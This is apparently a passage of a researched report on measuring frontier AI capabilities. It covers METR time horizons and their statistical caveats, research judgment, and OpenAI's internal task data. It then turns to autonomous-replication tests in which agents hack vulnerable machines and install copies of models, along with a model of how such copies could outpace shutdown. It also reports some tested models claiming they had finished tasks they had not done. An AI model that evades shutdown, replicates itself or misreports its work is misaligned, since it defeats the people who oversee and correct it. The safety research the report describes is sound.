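METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which introduced the measure in March 2025, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At the start of that period, GPT-2 could complete tasks of about two seconds. By early 2025, the best models almost always completed tasks of under four minutes but succeeded on fewer than 10% of those over about four hours.

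The original suite had 170 tasks, only 14 of which took eight hours or more. The January 2026 version more than doubled the number of long tasks to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. Some models' time horizons changed considerably, with GPT-5's rising by 55% and that of one GPT-4 version falling by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models had not changed, and METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

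| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

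The figures in every row but the last date from January. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting error, and the correction lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR needs many failures on tasks beyond the 50% point to locate that point, and the model failed few tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the exact figure should not be taken literally. Cotra adds that, of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 completed 14 at least once and four reliably. Joel Becker, also of METR, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to eight or 20 hours.

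According to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours in May 2026, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but METR pays people at least $50 an hour to do its tasks, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers could take weeks away from their jobs to try it.

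On 20 November 2026, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. The time horizon is still growing exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows roughly tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months. The models did much worse on work that calls for judgment.

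Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has estimated that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam reproduces this estimate. Todd derived it from Anthropic's internal index of model ability, not from agents' results on tasks of that length, so it is only a reasonable guess.

### How far to trust the numbers

Two re-analyses from autumn 2026 examine different weak points. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, asked whether human time is a good stand-in for difficulty. They used item-response theory, the branch of statistics behind standardised exams, which estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question together. In their model, an AI of ability $\alpha$ attempts a task of difficulty $\theta$:

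$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\theta, \qquad \theta = f(\log_2 t) + \text{variation between tasks}$$

The function $f$ converts human time into difficulty for an AI. METR in effect assumes that $f$ is a straight line, so that every doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to follow the data.

Nguyen and Fithian found that $f$ is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 20-minute task is therefore hardly more difficult for an AI than a three-minute one. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one took much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian set aside groups of tasks and predicted the results, their model did better than the straight-line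 version on all 12 measures. The gains came mostly from older AI models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and the two methods nearly agreed for the strongest AI models.

The line may not stay straight beyond 30 hours, where METR's earlier suites had no tasks. If $f$ has another flat stretch between two days and two months, a small gain in ability would carry an agent across all of it, and the laboratory could see its assistant's horizon jump from days to months between one version and the next. If $f$ is steep there, progress could appear to stall while the models were still improving.

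The other re-analysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), accounts for uncertainty in the human task times. METR treats each time as exact, even when it comes from one or two people or from an expert's estimate. Yet METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. Carrying this uncertainty through to the final results changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis and widened the intervals around individual horizons by 14%.

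A systematic error would distort the horizons more. If METR's contractors were consistently faster or slower than the typical professional, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from five to 28 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%, because a task that some people fail probably takes longer than the successful attempts indicate. METR may also have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, though this hasn't been tested. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons may have grown faster than the chart shows.

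Other corrections lower the horizon instead. When human times are noisy, the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately the ones with overestimated times. METR added more noise to its data, measured the effect on the results, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that Opus 4.6's horizon should come down by 25 to 40%, though METR stresses how uncertain the method is. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the same model's horizon from 12 hours to about seven, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on the five RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

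A published horizon could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and perhaps by more, but the rapid growth in horizons is well established. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a twofold error amounts to only 3.6 months of progress, and a tenfold error to only a year. Long-range forecasts are less reliable. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four reasonable growth curves to the January data and found that they described the past equally well but disagreed strongly about the future. A laboratory would do better to test each new assistant than to estimate its horizon from a trend line.

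### Planning or skill at software

METR's original case for the measure supports the idea that it captures agentic skill. In 2025, agents often seemed to know enough for each step of a task but to struggle to string the steps together. If that was what held them back, an increase in the horizon from minutes to days must largely reflect better planning and recovery from mistakes. METR also excludes work that divides easily into independent pieces, so an agent can't reach a long horizon through volume alone.

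But a task can take a person a long time because it has many steps that depend on one another, or because it requires knowledge the person has to look up. A programmer who rarely writes code for graphics chips might spend much of the eight hours on the trading program reading documentation and fixing misunderstandings, while a model that already knows the subject could write most of the code in one go. According to METR, a main reason agents are faster than people is that they look up less and often write in one attempt what a person would build up gradually. Eight hours of human work may then take the agent only a short sequence of actions and little planning. The doubling of horizons probably reflects greater expertise as well as better planning, and the overall figure doesn't separate them.

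Two agents with the same time horizon could differ greatly in agentic skill, so the record of an agent's work is a better guide to that skill. An agent that tried one approach for hours, recognised that it could not succeed and found another showed agentic skill, while an agent that produced a correct program in its first ten minutes mainly showed that it could program.

Poor planning also matters less in software tasks, because an agent can run its program, see what breaks and try again as often as its time limit allows. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points to METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real ones. None of the original tasks involved other agents, few required careful use of a scarce resource, and very few penalized mistakes. Witkin concludes from these and other faults that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will transform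 work or endanger people. That goes too far, because an agent that can't keep a two-day software project on course is unlikely to manage a much longer scheme against opposition. But his criticism does apply to success on the benchmark. An agent hiding from a security team has opponents, limited means and perhaps no second chance, and a 16-hour horizon in METR's suite is little evidence of skill under those conditions.

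Training may widen the gap between models' skill at software and their skill at strategy. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can check answers in these fields automatically and repeatedly reward a model for correct ones, which is harder to do for a year-long deception.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar and that much of the recent improvement probably came from tools such as code interpreters, not from better underlying models. The source of the improvement matters for forecasting but less for danger, since harm would come from the whole system, tools included. Whether 50% is too low depends on the consequences of failure. It is far too low for a company that wants to hand over its accounts, but more than enough for an agent to be dangerous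 if it can fail without anyone noticing. An agent whose first failure would expose it needs much greater reliability, so its 80% or 99% horizon is the better guide.

The laboratory's supposedly narrow assistant could reach a long horizon on METR's full suite and still be a true specialist, just as it could with a high score on interpretability tasks, because an alignment research assistant works on software and machine learning all day. The laboratory could learn more by calculating one horizon for the cybersecurity tasks and another for long projects in subjects absent from the assistant's training. If the horizon on those projects is also a day or more, the laboratory should stop treating the assistant as narrow.

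## Research judgment and transfer to unfamiliar work

Research judgment is the ability to choose well what to do when feedback is slow or unclear. A researcher who spends three months studying deception instead of some other fault may wait a year to learn whether the choice was good, and may never learn what the other project would have found. An agent repairing a robot's control software, by contrast, can find out at once whether the wheels still slip. Transfer is the ability to perform well on work unlike anything in a system's training. Automatically scored tasks measure neither ability well, and the laboratory needs to know about both before it can call its assistant narrow.

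### Why automatic checks aren't enough

Developers improve models at programming and mathematics largely by rewarding answers that a program has checked. With enough of this training, a true specialist and a general system could both excel at every task in the specialist's field that has an automatic check.

Some evidence suggests that gains from this training do not extend far beyond the kinds of tasks it covers. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models solve unusual machine-learning problems without external tools. This may be because developers have not concentrated their recent training on that format. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison, so it could easily have missed a modest acceleration.

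Transfer is different from breadth. A model trained in every field would be broad even if nothing it learned in one field helped it in another. It would be just as dangerous as a model that learned a few fields and worked out the rest, but the laboratory would have to test it field by field. Good results in ten fields are a reason to expect a good result in the eleventh only if skill transfers.

### Designing evaluations and scoring philosophy

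The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers score the design. This is a good test because an evaluation can run without errors and still be worthless if it rewards memory instead of skill or is so easy that every model passes. The designer has to foresee such flaws. In another task, models score philosophical arguments. No program can check whether an argument is good, and fluent writing can make a bad one look better.

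The models did worse than humans on the philosophical arguments. The result for evaluation design is less clear. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year ago were "clearly below the bar".

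Both statements could be true if a competent attempt meets the bar but isn't necessarily useful. For example, an applicant's test exercise can be good enough to earn an interview but not good enough to use. This is only a guess at what METR means by the bar. Either way, the models still don't design evaluations as well as METR would need, though they have improved noticeably within a year.

It is hard to say more about the speed of that improvement, because a rating like "borderline above the bar" can't be used to calculate a doubling time and the scores depend on the tastes of one organisation's staff. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

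The evaluation task is directly relevant to alignment research. An assistant that can't tell an informative test from a useless one could spend a month carefully measuring the wrong thing, so it would need close supervision however long its time horizon was.

### How much progress an agent can buy

In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure that shows more directly where agents run out of ideas. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement on a problem. With less money than that, the agent is the better buy; with more, the human is. If $A(x)$ is the percentage improvement an agent achieves with $x$ dollars, and people need $c$ dollars for each 1%, the horizon is the budget $x^*$ at which

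$$A(x^*) = \frac{x^*}{c}$$

METR estimated the work behind improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. Two of the most active contributors told METR how long they had spent on six of their improvements, which came to about 14 hours for each 1% gain. METR also used a language model to estimate the work behind every step, which gave roughly 16 hours per 1%, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

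METR then gave agents up to $10,000 and five days each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions. Both agents had mistaken random variation for success, and their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 made the training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster.

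The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. METR recalculated them for a lower and a higher cost, and multiplying out its figures gives the improvement at which agent and human break even:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain at that point | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
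| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

Between the second row and the third, the horizons more than quadruple, but the gains barely change. By that stage the agents had almost stopped finding improvements, so extra spending added very little. The dollar figures are therefore unreliable, but the finding that these agents made little further progress after a gain of about 1% to 1.5% is fairly solid.

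METR explains the pattern by comparing research to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the apples within its reach, so a second run finds few left. People are slower but can reach more of the tree. So even if an agent beats a human on a $1,000 budget, running it a hundred times won't produce a hundred times the progress.

What the agents tried supports this. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of them small changes to a few settings. The speedrun's maintainer, who reviewed the best ideas, called them "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. Some were brittle tricks, such as freezing part of the network once the score was very close to the target. The maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was a faster way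 of loading the training data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing each step of the process, as a good human engineer would.

The speedrun has an automatic score, so the agents had feedback on how they were doing, but they were poor at deciding what to try next. The human contributors also spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one spent about 20 hours on dead ends around a single improvement. The difference seems to be that the humans kept coming up with different ideas.

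Some features of the experiment put the agents at a disadvantage. Computing time for experiments made up 70 to 90% of most agents' costs, while the human figure covers only labour. METR doubts, however, that cheaper experiments would have raised the agents' best results by much. The starting record already contained improvements found by AI, so some of the easier ones were no longer available. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test Claude Opus 5 or the other models that were newest in July. These models might well have done better.

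METR also had agents start from a much older record, and found that the agents' training data had contaminated the result. An agent that remembers the published solutions can appear to have excellent judgment. This is a problem for any test of transfer, because testers outside the company that developed a model seldom know what it was trained on.

### Other fields and stricter graders

Time horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, but from very different levels. METR (2026) found that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software. Operating a computer by sight is the outlier, as an agent with a 12-hour horizon in software might manage only seven to 18 minutes. METR attributes the difference partly to poor perception. A model may plan a task well but fail because it misreads a button, so a short horizon in a new field does not always mean that planning ability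 has failed to transfer. Better visual perception might lengthen the horizon very quickly.

In some collections of tasks, a task's size does not predict how hard it is for AI. One is SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, where a job's price should reflect how long it takes. OpenAI found no correlation between the price and a model's chance of success, which puzzled METR.

Benchmarks also tend to overstate the rate of progress because of how developers choose the tasks. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't yet do but may be able to do in one or two years. Developers tend to leave out work that looks hopeless for AI or that nobody knows how to score.

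Agents' scores on the same task can depend on how the work is graded. METR reports in its FAQ that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests grade it. Code can pass every test and still be unreadable or break something nobody thought to test.

Witkin builds much of his case against the time horizon on this difference. METR rated its original tasks on 16 signs of messiness, including whether a single mistake has serious consequences and whether the situation changes while the agent works. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. He also worries that models may have memorised answers. He could identify 35 of the 46 task families taken from HCAST, and 21 of them had either public tasks or public solutions. He considers the completion times recorded for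 humans unreliable because METR found many of its contractors through its staff's professional contacts, used about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour, which rewards slowness.

METR had already conceded the point about messy tasks, and now describes its suite as much "cleaner" than real work. The 30% ceiling also applies to models from early 2025 and before, the best of which had horizons of only about an hour on the whole suite. METR also paid bonuses for speed, including one for the fastest successful attempt, which weakens the objection about pay. Memorised answers are a more serious problem, though when METR tested Opus 4.6 without public tasks in 2026, its horizon was still about seven hours. Witkin is right that the headline figure is a poor guide to messy work, but that doesn't mean agents will stay bad at it.

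### Work set by OpenAI's researchers

OpenAI has data on messier work because its own researchers now give agents tasks all day. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction is important because, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

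According to OpenAI, AI agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The rates differed greatly by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's published figures with others from the same study that appeared in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. Some categories may overlap.

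| Type of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

Judgment doesn't seem to be the only difficulty. Analysis, which relies on it more, ranks near the top, and code for running finished models ranks near the bottom, even though engineers can measure whether that code works and how fast it runs. Length may be part of the reason, since answering a question usually takes less time than building a system. Unfamiliarity may also contribute. OpenAI runs its models on its own software, and an agent can't learn that software's peculiarities from public code. The low rate for evaluation environments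 fits METR's finding that models struggle to design evaluations.

According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said their idea began to work only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers responsible for later training and for safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Some staff complained that agents lack "research taste", but one had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

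These recollections come from people with an interest in the answer, who may remember their own contributions best. Researchers' preferences can also affect figures on delegation. OpenAI found in September that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote, but that shows what researchers asked for, and a researcher who enjoys choosing projects has little reason to delegate that choice.

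In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the company data to argue that the usual charts badly overstate what AI can do. He finds that, at 80% success, time-horizon estimates on METR's scale are 33 times too long for OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times too long for Google's. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had expected, so the gap is widening.

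METR's supporters can reply that much of this gap comes from timing newcomers instead of experts. If experts are ten times faster, OpenAI's gap shrinks to a factor of about three. Naam also derives his benchmark figures from a general index of model ability, using the rule that every five points double the 80% horizon. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, though a newer model would presumably have a longer horizon.

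His claim about growth is harder to dismiss. METR's formula, applied to OpenAI's success rates for March and October, gives these rough horizons:

| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Agents became much better at long tasks they had usually failed, but the length of task they could complete reliably barely grew. The curve of success against task length became flatter, so length now explains less of the difference between tasks that succeed and tasks that fail. Other factors must explain more of it, perhaps missing context, vague instructions or poor judgment.

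The calculation uses only two success rates for each month, and the 80% figures are far below two hours, where the data begin. OpenAI also warns that researchers changed what they delegated. The true growth was faster than calculated if they gave agents harder tasks as the models improved, and slower if they learned to avoid tasks at which agents fail. The September study also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably included much of the work that depends most on judgment.

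### Narrowness or delay

The laboratory needs to compare its assistant's results across fields, because it can't tell from the gap between checked work and judgment in one field whether the assistant is general or narrow. Suppose the assistant completes 80% of automatically checked interpretability tasks but only 40% of those that require judgment. In an unfamiliar subject, such as planning deliveries for a supermarket, figures of 75% and 35% would mean that the assistant is general and has mediocre judgment everywhere, while 15% and 10% would mean that it is narrow.

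METR's judgment tasks, the speedrun and OpenAI's data all concern general-purpose models, mostly doing AI research. They show that these models are weaker when goals are vague or ideas are scarce. A model can have this weakness and still be capable across many fields, so the weakness is poor evidence that a model is narrow.

A delay is the better explanation so far. Evaluation design improved from clearly inadequate to borderline in a year, agents doubled their success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, and horizons in other fields are rising along similar curves. The length of the delay is much less certain. Lengthening an 80% horizon by a factor of 33 takes about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at METR's latest benchmark rate of 3.6 months per doubling, or about eight years at the rate implied by OpenAI's two months of data.

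How the gap closes also matters. A developer could pay experts to grade thousands of evaluation designs and train a model on the grades. The model would probably become better at designing evaluations, but this would be little reason to expect better judgment about fraud. If its judgment also improved in subjects the training left out, a laboratory could no longer keep an assistant safe by choosing its training data carefully. The laboratory can test for this wider improvement by giving each new version the same kinds of judgment task inside and outside the assistant's field, with graders who don't know whether a person or an AI did the work.

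An agent with weak judgment could still do harm through tasks that give quick feedback. An agent trying to break into a computer usually learns within seconds whether an attempt has worked, and can try something else. Copying itself to a rented server gives equally quick feedback, because the new copy either starts or doesn't. Deceiving its overseers for a year would be harder, because the agent would have to guess what they suspected, with little feedback until they caught it.

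## Tests of autonomous replication

Testers chose autonomous replication as an early marker of danger mainly because an AI system that can obtain resources and keep copies of itself running without human help could evade the simplest remedy for misbehaviour, switching it off. The AI Security Institute thinks the harm could range from a spam bot that is hard to shut down to costly cyberattacks. Replication is also convenient to test because it has a clear result and shares its first steps with many other harmful schemes.

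### What counts as a copy

To replicate, an agent must copy the file that holds its model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced. It must also load the weights onto a computer with enough memory, start the software that runs them, and attach a scaffold so that the copy can act.

The Alignment Forum post *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that agents such as OpenClaw consist of small text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, which direct a model running elsewhere. Such an agent could copy itself instantly, but the company running the model could disable every copy it identified. An agent that carries its own weights doesn't depend on such a company, but it may have to move a hundred gigabytes, about two million times as much.

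Replication is different from self-improvement. A thousand perfect copies of a model get more work done than one, but each is exactly as capable as the original. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that models that copy their weight files can't evolve, because natural selection needs variation.

Replication alone is also poor evidence of general ability. Hintze built language models with about 1.2 million parameters whose only skill is to write out a program that trains their successor. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of the 20 offspring were exact copies. Many computer worms also can't do anything except reproduce. A replication test is informative about agentic skill only if the agent has to navigate unfamiliar computers and recover from failures.

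Making a copy does not guarantee that the copy will survive. If an administrator deletes it after an hour, the agent has gained very little. A system might also resist shutdown without copying itself. The AI Security Institute counts lasting survival as part of autonomous replication, but many experiments stop as soon as the copy answers a question.

### RepliBench

To build RepliBench, the institute started from a successful replication and worked backwards, using a variant of fault-tree analysis, which engineers use to trace a failure to its possible causes. It arrived at four abilities:

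- obtaining resources, meaning the money or computing power to run copies
- obtaining the model's weights from wherever its developer keeps them
- replicating onto new computers
- persisting there for long periods without coming back under human control

The institute divided each ability into smaller ones until it could test them separately, which produced 86 tasks in 20 families. In one family, the agent opens an account with a cloud provider. In another, it sets up copies of itself across a network, and each copy must then set up more copies. The agents work in a sealed-off environment, mostly with simulated versions of outside services.

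The institute published its first results in April 2025. The best of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 15 of the 20 families more than half the time when it had ten attempts at a task, according to the AI Security Institute. On the hardest versions it did so in nine. This is a lower bar than it sounds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in ten is

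$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

which passes 50% once $p$ reaches 6.7%. A model could therefore meet the standard while failing more than nine times out of ten.

The models were good at tasks with clear interfaces, such as renting a suitable computer on a provider's website, and they persuaded some simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at the identity checks that financial companies require. They also struggled to set up lasting deployments and to get model weights past realistic defences. The institute concluded that the models posed no credible threat of replicating at the time.

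The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, shows scores rising quickly on 11 of the 20 task families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. They were still better at getting money and computers than at installing copies and keeping them running. The tasks are simplified. The institute had not seen any model spontaneously try to replicate.

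### From the parts to the whole

According to the institute, a model that can't do the RepliBench tasks probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all might still fail to replicate in practice.

Failing one step is good evidence of inability only if there is no way around that step. In April 2025, the models' failure at identity checks would have kept them from opening ordinary bank accounts. But an agent that takes over someone else's computer doesn't need a bank account, and an agent built on a freely available model doesn't need to steal any weights. A human accomplice could also supply a missing step. To rule out replication, testers need to find at least one step the agent can't do on every plausible route.

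The failure also has to reflect a real lack of ability. Some models in the institute's tests took no action but reported that they had finished the task. Others identified their surroundings as simulated and then refused to continue.

The opposite inference, from passing the steps to completing the chain, is weak because failures accumulate. Suppose that replication takes six steps, that an agent completes each of them 90% of the time, and that the failures are independent. The chance of completing all six is

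$$0.9^6 \approx 53\%$$

Other assumptions give very different answers from the same six scores:

| Assumption about failures | Chance of completing all six steps |
|---|---|
| Independent, with one attempt at each step | 53% |
| Independent, with two attempts at each step | 94% |
| One shared cause behind every failure | 90% |
| No two steps ever fail on the same occasion | 40% |

If the agent can retry a failed step once, each step succeeds 99% of the time, provided that the agent notices the first failure and the failure does no damage. An agent that sets off an alarm may not get a second attempt. Failures at different steps might also share a cause, such as an unusual kind of computer on which the agent fails every step. If one computer in ten is of this kind, the agent completes the whole chain on the other nine, and retrying on the tenth won't help. In the last row, each of the six steps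 fails in a different tenth of attempts, so 60% of all attempts fail.

Even the range of 40% to 94% holds only if an agent does as well on each step within the chain as it does when testers try that step alone. The true figure could be below 40%, because separate tests usually start from a tidy state, while each later step in a real chain starts from whatever the previous step left behind.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI, gives real figures for a simpler chain of steps. An agent found weaknesses in other computers about 80% of the time, exploited them 53% of the time and then copied itself 88% of the time, using some ready-made tools for the last step. Multiplied together, these rates come to about 37%.

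Because the probabilities of success at each step multiply, the ability to complete the whole chain can also arrive suddenly. If an agent improves from 70% to 90% on each of six independent steps, its chance of completing them all rises from 12% to 53%. A laboratory that tracked only the separate scores would see steady progress and might be surprised by how soon the agent could complete the whole chain.

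### Studies of complete replication

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed early on that AI had crossed the "red line" of self-replication. One response, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, accepted that the group's system had copied its weights and scaffold and adapted to errors, but judged that the system fell short of METR's threshold, which also requires an agent to acquire resources for itself. In later work by the same group, an open model with 32 billion parameters succeeded in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it access to the target computer.

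The next step was to make the agent gain that access itself. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and install a working copy of a model and its scaffold. They tested several Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights. The Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. This was not strictly self-replication, but it required most of the same skills.

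The table gives the percentage of runs that reached each stage, leaving out runs in which the model refused to take part.

| Stage reached | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took full control of the target | 100% | 100% | 97% | 58% |
| Copied the weights | 22% | 86% | 97% | 56% |
| Started the copied model | 11% | 70% | 94% | 33% |
| Copy answered requests | 6% | 16% | 81% | 33% |

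The share of runs that produced a working copy rose from 6% with Anthropic's Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Opus 4 already took control of the target in every run, so all of the improvement came from moving a large model to another computer and getting it to run. Passing the early steps is therefore weak evidence that an agent can replicate. A test that ended once the agent controlled the target would have given Opus 4.5 a perfect score, even though it produced a working copy in only 16% of runs.

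OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it cooperated, but it refused more than half the time, so its success rate over all runs was 15%. The higher figure is more useful to a laboratory worried about theft of the model, because a thief would try to remove the refusals.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B, given a single instruction, spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours. Each new copy broke into the next machine without human help. A chain of copies is stronger evidence than a single copy, but this was one successful run. A larger Qwen model succeeded 19% of the time on the first target and only 9% and 6% on the second and third, which had different weaknesses.

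The targets were very easy to attack because each had a known weakness and no defences, and the agents knew its address. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares such test environments to "soft jelly". He expects that even moderate monitoring in a real company would make the outcome much less frightening, because sending 100 gigabytes across a network is hard to miss. Air and colleagues accept much of this and think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding computers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough.

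In October 2026, Anthropic tested whether small models could spread through cheap, poorly secured devices such as smart ovens and television boxes, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security steps removed. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, considers GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, though behind the best American models.

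Anthropic predicted that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, and that small replicators carrying their own weights would follow soon after. It also said no rogue replicator existed yet. Chris Canal, whose company evaluates AI models, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have guessed the summer of 2027. Michael Bailey, who studies computer worms at Georgia Tech, was less impressed because the network was emulated and the break-in was trivial. He also thought "self-replicating" was partly a misnomer because Anthropic had split models across several devices. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complained of "vendor exaggeration" in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026).

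These criticisms count heavily against any claim that AI could already spread across the internet, but much less against the evidence that agents can install and run copies once they have a suitable computer. Palisade's strongest agent did that in most of its runs. Its targets' lack of defences made the break-in easier, but the agent still had to load a model into memory.

### What a population of copies would need

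One copy of an AI agent on a badly protected computer poses little threat. In 2024 METR described "rogue replication", in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Air and colleagues credit that analysis with defining it as a distinct threat. Its severity would depend on whether the copies could multiply faster than people removed them.

As with an infection, the population grows only if the average copy produces more than one working copy before somebody shuts it down. If a copy makes $n$ attempts in its lifetime and each succeeds with probability $p$, the condition is

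$$R = np > 1$$

At the larger Qwen model's 19% success rate on its first target, six attempts would be enough to average at least one success. At its 6% rate on the third target, it would take 17. Air and colleagues report that a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy could make 17 attempts in less than a day. They compare this speed with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intruder.

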